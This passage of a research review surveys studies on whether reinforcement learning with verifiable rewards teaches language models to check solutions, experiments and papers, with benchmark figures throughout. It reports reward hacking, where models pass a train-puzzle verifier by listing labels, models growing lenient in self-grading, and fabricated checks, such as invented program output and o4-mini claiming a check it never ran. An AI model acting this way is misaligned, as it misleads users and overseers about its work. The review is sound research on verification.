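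The 7B model's accuracy at judging MATH500 solutions rose from 73.2% to 87.2% after training. On the same solutions, GPT-4o scored 85.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2%. But about 83.6% of the solutions were right, so approving all of them would have scored less than 4 points below the trained model. A 1.5B model's accuracy at judging AIME 2024 solutions rose from 38.0% to 56.7%, but rejecting all of them would have scored about 57%.

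Planted errors give a better test, because the model has to recover from the mistake. Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked their models to continue the solutions. The model trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often than the model trained to solve, and the latter was only marginally better than the untrained model. This result supports their main claim more strongly than the 7B judging scores do.

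Training to judge also improved solving. On six test sets, the models rewarded only for verdicts solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of the problems, from smallest to largest, close to the results of training to solve. The 7B model wrote about a quarter as much text as the copy trained to solve, which Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer empty checks. But it solved only 11.7% of AIME 2025, against 18.1% for that copy, so some of the copy's extra text was probably useful.

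A verdict alone doesn't show where the mistake is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a model to find the mistake, which is easier with a correct solution at hand. One copy of Qwen3-8B is given the problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution, and writes a verdict with comments. A second copy is given only the problem and the attempt, and learns to produce what the first copy would have written. The second copy is also rewarded for correct verdicts. After training, it works without a reference.

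A solver and this checker then took turns for up to 20 rounds, with the solver revising after each rejection. On problems that Qwen3-8B normally solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with an untrained copy. The gain was larger on science questions that the model had failed in every earlier attempt. It solved 1.5% of them without checking, 2.1% with an untrained checker and 21.0% with the trained checker.

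Wu and Raghunathan also tested whether learning to solve problems teaches checking. They trained Qwen3-8B on solving until it stopped improving, then had it check its own solutions. It was only slightly better at this than the original Qwen3-8B, which is further evidence, from a newer model, that the benefit is small. Rewarding only the verdict also helped little. In another test, they gave the solver perfect verdicts so that only the comments differed. On the harder problems, comments from the untrained checker improved accuracy by 5.2 points over only saying that the solution seemed wrong, and comments from the trained checker added another 3.2 points.

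All these methods use an answer key or a reference solution during training. Without such outside information, a model that rewards itself can grow more lenient in judging its own responses, which raises its rewards without improving the responses. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this failure in training on instruction following.

### Larger models

The controlled comparisons of solving and judging only cover models with up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence for larger models is mostly what developers noticed while building them.

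The best-documented case is DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues built on DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model than the ones above. When they asked their proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. The model could use outside criticism to improve a proof, but it was less rigorous than the verifier in assessing its own work.

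To train the verifier, mathematicians scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to predict the scores. A second model then checked whether the flaws it reported were real, which removed the incentive to invent them. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The proof-writing model then trained on a combined reward:

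reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own analysis

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately and 0 if the model claims it is perfect. A perfect proof that the model recognizes as perfect earns 1.

With extensive searching and checking, the finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. When it did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof. Large models can therefore learn to check mathematics well without a reference solution, but this one needed rewards for checking and initial scores from humans.

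Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same gap in a model with 560 billion parameters. It states that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own work without an answer key. Meituan therefore added periods of judging practice when progress in solving stalled, and reports that the model learned faster as a result. The report gives no judging scores. It is also not fully independent support, because three of the researchers behind *Learning to Self-Verify* work at Meituan.

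If training models to solve problems doesn't reliably teach them to judge solutions, even in mathematics, they may have less checking skill to carry over to experiments than their traces suggest. This is fairly well supported for small models but uncertain for the strongest ones. A frontier model may judge solutions much better simply because it solves problems much better, and its developer may also have trained it to check, as DeepSeek and Meituan did.

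Better judging that comes from better solving may also have limited use in an experiment. If the agent with the leaked film reviews repeats its work on the same files, it will get about 97% again.

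## What training on checkable problems changes in open-ended tasks

The experiments on solving and judging used mathematics, where researchers can check a verdict against an answer key. Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or designing an experiment, have many acceptable answers and no answer key. RLVR might still improve a model's work on these tasks, because habits learned on checkable problems could transfer.

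### Separating the prompts from the reward

The simplest way to look for transfer is to test released models. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* evaluates more than 20 open reasoning models, and for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other domains. But these models differ in starting model, data and training method, any of which could explain the lack of transfer.

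In a controlled test, researchers train copies of one model and change one thing at a time. RLVR on mathematics differs from the training that developers use for conversation in both the prompts and the source of the reward. For conversation, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences to score a whole response without a reference answer.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied only these two factors. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts for 60 rounds with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions (mostly on science and engineering) or open-ended chat requests. The table shows accuracy on mathematics and code, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. The win rate, adjusted for length, is the share of responses that a judge model prefers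 to those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

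Transfer was stronger from chat to mathematics and code than in the other direction. Chat training, which used no reference answers, nearly matched mathematics training on mathematics and code. Mathematics training with a verifier also improved conversation, but its win rate there was less than half that of chat training.

Yin and colleagues conclude that large gains in conversation require a reward model, but the prompts seem to matter at least as much. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on mathematics prompts added 4.4 points to the win rate, while keeping the reward model and replacing mathematics prompts with chat prompts added 26.9. The experiment didn't test chat prompts with a verifier, because chat requests have no reference answers, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward on the most open-ended prompts.

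The ranking seems reliable. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower win rates (8.9% for mathematics with a verifier and 21.9% for chat) but put them in the same order, and an 8B model showed the same pattern. More checkable data did not close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions reached only 30.3%.

AlpacaEval grades the quality of single responses, and the models gave them without a long reasoning trace, so these results don't measure checking. A response that falsely claims to have verified a figure could still win if the judge doesn't notice.

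A test of whether checking transfers could keep this design and change the measurement. Experimenters would give each copy open-ended work with and without planted errors, then count the errors it corrects and its false alarms. Existing studies of open-ended tasks each cover only part of this test.

### Giving one model another model's reasoning

A check inside a reasoning trace can only help if the trace affects the answer. Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, measured how much it does by splitting the work between two models. One model wrote the reasoning, and another read it and wrote the final answer. They used Qwen3 models of three sizes on difficult mathematics problems and on AlpacaEval:

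| Reasoning by | Answer by | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.7B | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B | 1.7B | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| 8B | 8B | 83.5% | 67.7% |

In mathematics, the larger model's reasoning accounted for 15.5 points of the 16.5-point gap between the first and last rows. On AlpacaEval, it accounted for 10.6 of 21.7 points, or about half. Good reasoning therefore also helps with open-ended requests, but the model that writes the answer matters much more there than in mathematics.

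This experiment does not fully support the paper's title, because it compares models of different sizes rather than one model before and after RLVR, and a larger model also has more knowledge.

A second experiment did compare models before and after training, but the training used open-ended questions and a reward model. On questions written by experts, training raised the 1.7B model's average reward from 0.1842 to 0.2182. Li, Pang and Yu then had one version of the model write the reasoning and the other write the answer. The trained model's reasoning followed by the original model's answer scored 0.1849, about 2% of the gain. The original model's reasoning followed by the trained model's answer scored 0.2148, or 90% of the gain. The model had learned to write better answers, but its reasoning had hardly improved. The pattern was weaker in two models from other families, where the new reasoning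 alone produced about 23% and 45% of the gain.

The same swap gave a different result after training on mathematics. Combining the trained model's reasoning with the original model's answering raised accuracy from 55.0% to 62.6%, close to the fully trained model's 64.2%. The reverse combination reached 62.5%, so the paper's claim that reasoning drives the gain in mathematics is too strong. But reasoning did improve in mathematics, while it barely improved on the open-ended questions.

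The team's explanation is that solving mathematics problems requires a sound chain of steps, whereas on open-ended questions a model can earn a higher reward by polishing only the answer. If so, careful checking during reasoning earns little reward on such questions. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also finds that reasoning models trained only on checkable domains do not generalize well to ordinary chat.

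### Reflecting on a task with rules but no answer key

Better answers and reasoning are still not the same as better self-correction. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) is the closest test of self-correction. It asked eight models to produce new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

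A valid new question must have a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer and simple arithmetic, and it must not copy the existing test. The task is open-ended because many questions would qualify, but a judge can still check each rule.

In each session, the tested model produced four questions. Three language models graded them, and a question failed if any grader found a broken rule. The tested model then explained what was wrong with the failed questions, wrote itself advice and tried again. In half of the 64 sessions the model had to invent the questions, and in the other half it could look for suitable trick questions from outside the test.

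Reflection raised the pass rate from 23% to 44%. But 484 of the 567 second attempts that failed (85%) did so in the same way as the first attempt.

A few kinds of failure were so common that many of the repeats in the 85% figure would occur by chance. When the team matched failures at random within each version of the task, 74.7% were still repeats, so the models repeated their original failures about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict. The 85% also excludes second attempts that succeeded. Retrying without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, so much of the improvement may have come from having another try.

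OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini asserted the result of a check it had not done. It considered a well-known riddle about lily pads, mentioned the rule against copying the test, and wrongly stated that the riddle was not part of the test. After the question failed, the model defended the same choice and submitted it again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked. Comparing the riddle with such a list would have tested o4-mini's claim.

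Even so, the task was easier in one respect than checking an experiment, because the graders had already identified the failed questions and the models only had to diagnose and repair them. An agent whose test data has leaked must first notice that something is wrong.

Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others. The reported average gains in pass rate are 0.036 for the five reasoning models and 0.111 for the other three, which would mean that reasoning models gained less. But these averages conflict with the paper's results for individual models, which give both groups a gain of about 0.22 and so show neither an advantage nor a disadvantage for reasoning models.

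Each model had only eight sessions, and the models, which included o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, are from 2025 or earlier. They also came from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR. The graders agreed only moderately with human reviewers, which adds some uncertainty. The study is a warning that self-correction on open-ended tasks can be poor, but it is weak evidence of how current models perform.

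### How an imperfect verifier shapes checking

A verifier rewards any answer that passes its test, whether or not the model used the skill the test was meant to measure. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* using puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the correct labels.

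A model can pass this test by listing the answers (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on) instead of finding a rule. To catch such shortcuts, the team renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colors and other properties. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because it uses the old names.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano took it 368 times. GPT-5-mini never took it at its lowest reasoning setting, but took it 32 times at the medium setting and 83 times at the highest, so more reasoning did not protect against it. Some of the lists were written in the form of a rule.

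Helff and colleagues describe the shortcut as specific to models trained with RLVR, and no model without this training used it. But two of the three Olmo 3 models, which had this training, never used the shortcut, and GPT-5-nano accounts for nearly three-quarters of all cases. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7B Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the trains. After about 250 steps, the copy trained with the usual verifier began to score higher on the original puzzles than on the renamed ones, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The gap stayed close to zero for the copy trained with the renaming verifier.

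The experiment did not measure self-checking, but the GRPO formula shows how such a verifier could make checks more lenient. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a puzzle. Two find the rule, six list the trains and eight fail. The usual verifier passes both the rules and the lists, so all eight passing attempts get an advantage of +1.

Suppose one of the six list-writing attempts includes a stricter check. The model checks whether its answer would work for new trains, rejects the list, and runs out of space before it finds the rule. The attempt's reward is 0, and its advantage falls from +1 to about −0.9. Training makes the stricter check less likely, although it correctly rejected the list. An attempt with a lenient check that only confirms the labels still gets the full reward.

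Under the renaming verifier, only the two real rules pass. They score about +2.6, and every other attempt scores about −0.4. Rejecting a list no longer lowers the score, and it raises the score whenever the model goes on to find the rule.

Training on code that must pass unit tests could have the same effect. It rewards the model for checking what the tests check, and in the leaked film reviews example, all the tests pass. Such training does not specifically teach the model to check where the data came from.

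Researchers disagree about how much damage verifier errors do, according to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026). Some hold that RLVR tolerates noise of up to 20% with little harm and that any cheating predates the training. Others hold that RLVR amplifies cheating. Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of error. Random errors give the model no pattern to exploit, but if a verifier always accepts lists, the model can learn to write lists. The number of errors alone does not determine the damage, since two repairs in the same paper that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

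Developers may not see the problem in their training data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that average reward can rise while correctness falls, and that even the complete training record does not help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

### Answers that do not depend on the reasoning

Even a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer does not grade the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to study what happens to the reasoning during such training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 separate tasks, including algorithms, logic puzzles and geometry.

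The first is causal importance. The team cut the reasoning trace off at each point and measured the probability of the model's final answer:

causal importance = average distance between the answer's probability with the shortened trace and with the full trace

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value near zero means the model would have given its answer with about the same confidence without the reasoning.

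The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning contains enough to reach an answer. GPT-4o-mini answered from the trace with the explicit answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The trace counted as sufficient if the two answers matched.

On 19 of the 40 tasks, the causal importance of the reasoning fell during training, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task of rearranging a matrix, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate results.

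The team then trained another copy to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this copy did as well as the one that reasoned, or slightly better. On the other tasks, the copy that reasoned scored an average of 18 points higher. The model had evidently learned some tasks without needing its written reasoning, so checks in that reasoning had little chance to affect its answers on those tasks.

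The result shows that right answers can become more common without the reasoning becoming more useful, even when every task has an automatic grader. Low causal importance doesn't prove that every check was performative, because a working check of a right answer also has little effect on that answer's probability.

The problem was fixable on these tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first trained the model on 64 reasoning traces from o3-mini for eight tasks with low scores. Causal importance then rose to about 0.4 during reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without the traces. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, with no clear loss of accuracy.

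### Evidence that the habit spreads

Other studies are more encouraging. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) tested models on formal questions about cause and effect. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, those trained with RLVR did better than those fine-tuned to predict the answer directly on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on. The 3B models failed to reason both before and after RLVR. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) cites several studies in which training on mathematics and code improved general reasoning and performance on agent tasks, although in its own experiments on artificial tasks, performance sometimes collapsed on unfamiliar problems.

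The clearest evidence about self-correction comes from *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), which compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models, mostly from the same families, on six benchmarks that included logic, general knowledge and visual puzzles. GPT-4o labeled about 15,000 responses. Self-correction appeared in 21 to 55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3 to 15% of the chat models'. The difference held on every benchmark, so the habit is not confined to mathematics.

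Its value varied more. The team measured how often a model reached the right answer after at least one detected failure in its reasoning:

| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| Visual puzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

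Reasoning models recovered more than twice as often on the first three, no more often on the fourth, and less than half as often on the last. In mathematics, self-correction also seemed to work better in reasoning models. Nyandwi and colleagues compared several attempts at the same question and found that attempts with a self-correction were right more often than those without, by 27 percentage points for a reasoning model and 8 for its chat counterpart.

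Reasoning models did not improve in the same way at expressing confidence. They expressed doubt three to seven times as often as the other models, but doubt was a poor predictor of whether a given answer was wrong. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was among the best signs of a right answer, but both groups showed it about equally often. All the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and every benchmark had an answer key.

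In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single problem, repeated throughout training, and the model's scores rose in physics, chemistry, biology and many other subjects. The most effective problem, which they had language models write, was to calculate how many photons it takes to break the bonds between two strands of DNA. Average accuracy across the subject groups rose from 6.4% to 30.8%, compared with 19.5% after training on 8,000 mathematics problems.

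Much of this rise may come from learning to present answers correctly. On a sample of MMLU-Pro questions, the untrained model scored 4.7% and the model trained on the DNA problem scored 38.4%. On the full set, they scored 30.3% and 37.6%. Since the trained model scored about the same on both, the untrained model's 4.7% suggests a problem with how it answered more than with what it knew. Training on the DNA problem still raised the full-set score by about 7 points, compared with 1.4 points for training on the 8,000 problems.

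Li, Huang and colleagues also counted signs of checking, such as "verify", "recheck" and blocks of code, in each subject. These were generally more frequent after training on one problem than on thousands. "Verify" was more common in mathematics, and "re-evaluate" in science and engineering. But they found no direct connection between self-verification and better reasoning. The counts are also flawed because many uses of "wait" in computer science came from the wording of the questions.

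Such a phrase can mean little, as one of their physics examples shows. The problem is to calculate how strongly two copper coins would repel each other if the charges of protons and electrons differed very slightly. The model's solution includes the fact that each copper atom has 29 protons but never multiplies by 29, so it gets about 207,000 newtons instead of about 170 million. The model then writes a program "to ensure the accuracy of the result", followed by an output of 206,673, which seems to confirm its answer.

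The model couldn't run programs, so it made up the output. The program also mistakenly uses the full charge of a proton instead of the tiny difference, so it would have printed about 2 × 10¹⁷. The invented output instead matches the earlier calculation.

This is a plain example of a performative check, in a subject that the training problem did not cover. An agent that can run code would have received the real output and might have realized from the absurdly large number that the program had a mistake. To correct the answer, it would still have had to notice the missing factor of 29.

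## How well models find errors in research written by others

An agent may leave a mistake in its own experiment because it can't recognize scientific errors or because it doesn't look for them. Tests on other people's papers help separate these explanations, because the tester tells the model to look for errors and already knows some of them.

### Acknowledged errors and planted errors

Some tests use only errors that a paper's authors later confirmed. One is SPOT, which Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built for *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They drew on withdrawn papers and on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. SPOT contains 91 errors from 83 papers, and 32 of the errors led to a retraction.

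The people who made these mistakes missed them, so finding them is useful in practice, but the sample is skewed. Equations and proofs account for 37 of the mistakes and duplicated figures for 27, while only 2 concern the setup of an experiment. Son and colleagues also removed errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, which would have excluded the leaked film reviews.

Other testers plant errors in papers. They know exactly what they changed, can choose the type of error, and can run the same model on an unaltered copy. But planted errors may differ from natural ones. The first errors Litvak planted in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) were so basic that the models' scores immediately reached the top of the scale. Litvak then made the test harder, partly by deleting important passages instead of inserting mistakes. A score on planted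 errors therefore depends on how difficult the tester made them.

### Why recall is easier to measure than precision

Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Suppose researchers plant one error in a paper, and a model reports 20 problems, including that error. The model's recall on planted errors is 100%, but its precision could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, because the paper may also contain errors that nobody planted. An expert has to judge the other 19 reports to determine the precision.

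SPOT avoids this work by counting every report that matches no known error as false. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a precision of 6.1% by that rule. Its precision and recall together imply that it made about 315 reports per run, of which about 19 matched known errors. Experts examined some of the unmatched reports and found one that was right, about a surface area given in the wrong unit. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason not to treat SPOT's precision as a measure of how reliable each criticism is.

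False alarms are still a serious problem. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three open models checked published articles for "clear errors". All three reported errors in most articles, and Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost all.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a checker that used GPT-5 to find mistakes and then a second GPT-5 pass to remove false alarms. It reported 316 mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human reviewers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. In a separate test, it found 60.0% of 90 planted errors.

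The reviewers were team members, and all 60 papers came from those in which the checker had reported a potentially serious mistake. The team also told the checker to ignore experimental design. The 83.2% therefore applies to things like formulas, calculations and contradictions, and doesn't show how reliable a model's objections to an experiment would be.

### From SPOT to Google's Paper Assistant Tool

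In May 2025, o3 found 21.1% of SPOT's errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and no other configuration found more than about 6%. With four attempts per paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) tested newer systems on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, all from mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the harder ones, has separate agents examine them, and merges their reports.

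When a model checked a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis, in a single call, it accepted a false statement that the main theorem depended on. The Paper Assistant Tool constructed a counterexample to that statement.

Jayaram and colleagues point out that these results are not directly comparable with the 21.1%. They left out the figure errors, and their grader accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error, while SPOT's grader was stricter. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 had already reached 62.6% with four attempts. The newer model may also have seen some of the retraction notices in its training data. Models have probably improved, but by less than the rise from 21% to 90% suggests.

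Running a model repeatedly raises recall but lowers precision. In the team's example, each pass produces 10 reports and has a 10% chance of catching a critical error. After ten passes, someone has to read about 100 reports to find, on average, one critical error.

Google also offered the tool to authors before they submitted to two conferences. Of the 733 who answered a survey at the machine-learning conference ICML, 64.8% said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and 31% had run new experiments because of it. The tool's comments were evidently useful for experimental work too, although a survey can't measure how many experimental flaws the tool missed.

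### Planted errors in 30 recent papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a more detailed test with 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, that were too recent to have been in the models' training data. They made one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper. An altered copy usually contained four errors, one each in a citation, a number, the mathematics and the general text. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

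In one paper, for example, a 200-fold speedup cut a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The numerical error in the altered copy changed 4 minutes to 6, which doesn't fit the speedup. In another paper, the altered text justified a choice of data with "preliminary checks" that appeared nowhere else in the paper.

The team tested twelve reviewing systems. Some were single calls to a model without tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run programs and download papers. The team's own system, Skepthical, combined models from three companies with compulsory checks by computer algebra, Python code and retrieval of cited papers. The table shows the share of planted errors that six of the systems found:

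| System and instructions | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, numerical | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 91.1% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 61.0% | 91.1% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 42.2% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
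| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

OpenReviewer-8B, a small open model trained on about 79,000 human reviews, found less than 3% of the errors in each field, as did another small reviewing model. Training on reviews did not by itself produce a useful error finder.

The two Claude Code rows are both for Claude Opus 4.7 with the same tools, including Python, and differ only in the instructions. The one-sentence version asked for a referee report, while the detailed version explained what to check and how. In astrophysics, the agent wrote and ran 21 Python scripts with the detailed instructions and none with the one-sentence request.

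Much of the gain came just from naming the errors to look for. The team also wrote a shorter, 471-word set of instructions that listed the four types with brief examples. With these instructions, Claude Code found 53.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 66.7% in machine learning. In astrophysics, its recall on numerical errors rose from 42.2% to 88.9%. Evidently, the agent was already able to find many of these errors but had not looked for them.

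Some models need more prompting than others. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics research and 63.9% of those in machine learning research when given only a one-sentence request.

Claude Code did not use every tool it needed, even with detailed instructions. It could download cited papers but never did so in astrophysics, where it found only 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which was required to retrieve the papers, found 46.7%. In machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seemed better, requiring retrieval gave no advantage.

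For most systems, less than 10% of the problems reported in clean copies were clearly false. Reports about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the strongest models, 30% of these reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The shorter instructions also raised Claude Code's false-alarm rate in astrophysics from 7.4% to 16.7%, while the detailed ones lowered it to 3.5%.

The recall figures are more reliable than the false-alarm rates. Three language models judged whether a review had found each planted error, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher. When judges decided whether a general criticism of a clean paper was valid, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. A human who checked the recall judgments for one paper agreed with 127 of 132 and rejected the other five, in which the judges had credited a detection.

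### Flaws in reasoning and flaws in experiments

The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues leaves out missing controls and inadequate experiments because such flaws often have no clear right answer. The closest errors it includes are in the middle grade of general errors, which covers methods that contradict the results and evidence that doesn't exist. Systems found these less often than the supposedly subtler errors, such as typos. The more capable systems found an average of 41% of the middle grade in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning, compared with 54% and 71% of the subtle grade.

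Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared flaws in reasoning and experiments more directly. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. Their best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. Here are its results with GPT-5.5 on 24 papers, next to those of GPT-5.5 with a single prompt:

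| Planted error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning in a proof | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to a formula | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The models did best on experimental flaws, where they should have done worst if they had learned to check only mathematics. But the ranking is uncertain, because the reasoning errors occurred only in proofs, and so in at most six of the 24 papers, and the margins of error for reasoning and experiments overlap. The ranking also seems to depend on how testers construct the errors, since Zubeldia and colleagues got much better results on mathematics, with GPT-5.5 finding 74 to 91% of the errors.

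The experimental flaws could also be detected from the paper's text. They were reversed cause and effect, misread results, and selective reporting, such as a statement that the researchers ran an experiment several times and reported the best run. A filter kept an error only if it contradicted something else in the paper or was an obvious flaw in method, so an undisclosed data leak could not have passed.

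Litvak's test covered more of what a paper can omit. It used 10 psychology papers containing 100 errors, drawn from a list of 62 types that included faulty statistics, unsound measures and unjustified causal claims. GPT-5.5 found 71, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewer called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The other seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged their absence.

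*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found the same weakness in a test on flawed chains of reasoning, where omissions were the hardest errors for every model to find. Unlike a contradiction, an omission leaves no passage for the reader to point to. When prompted to look for omissions, models found more of them but also raised more false alarms.

If a report on the leaked film reviews mentions that the agent added a second public collection to the training data, a careful reviewer could ask whether that collection overlaps with the test file. Otherwise, the reviewer has to notice that the source of the training data is missing. Either way, the reviewer can only raise the question, and someone with the files has to answer it.

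### Being able to find an error and looking for it

Models asked to look for errors in research find many, including errors about experiments. So if agents check their own experiments poorly, it can't be only because they are generally unable to recognize scientific errors. The Claude Code comparison is the strongest evidence for this, because the same model with the same tools found about twice as many errors when its instructions named what to look for.

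But all of these tests prompt the model to look for errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that tests on withdrawn papers use prompts written specifically to extract errors, so they measure only raw ability. Even the one-sentence request in the Claude Code comparison asked for a referee report. An agent in the middle of an experiment may get no such request, and separate evidence is needed on how well it reviews its own projects.

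A model can also register an error without mentioning it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers gave small models faulty reasoning and trained a probe on their internal activity. The probe told faulty reasoning from sound almost perfectly, yet none of the four ordinary chat models expressed doubt in any of its 258 traces, and models in thinking mode did so only 1 to 2% of the time. The probe did not predict which answers would be wrong, however, so the models may not have been able to use the information it detected.

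Reviewing a finished paper is easier in some ways than checking an experiment. The paper puts the methods, numbers and conclusions side by side, so a reviewer can check them for contradictions. During an experiment, the agent has to decide what to measure and when to stop, often before there is a result to question. But unlike a reviewer, the agent can open the data and rerun the code. High recall on papers therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how well an agent could check its own work.

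Planted errors may also make models look better at finding errors than they are. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to write the errors and another to filter them, and they warn that this may favor mistakes that language models notice easily. The altered papers also contained a median of 46 planted errors each, far more than a reviewer would normally expect. One member of the team checked 40 of the errors by hand and found 33 clearly valid, which supports the quality of the errors but doesn't show that researchers make similar ones. Litvak likewise says that the match to natural errors is unknown.

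These objections weaken the inference most for faults like the leak. The evidence is much stronger for contradictions, miscalculations and misread results, which are visible in the text. An agent that leaves one of these errors in its own report may well have been able to find it.

None of the studies shows whether RLVR produced this ability. In the closest comparison, on 48 SPOT errors that a model could detect from the text alone, DeepSeek-R1 found 14.8% and DeepSeek-V3, which is not a dedicated reasoning model, found 1.9%. But the two models differ in more than RLVR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well with extended thinking (5.0%) and without it (5.8%).

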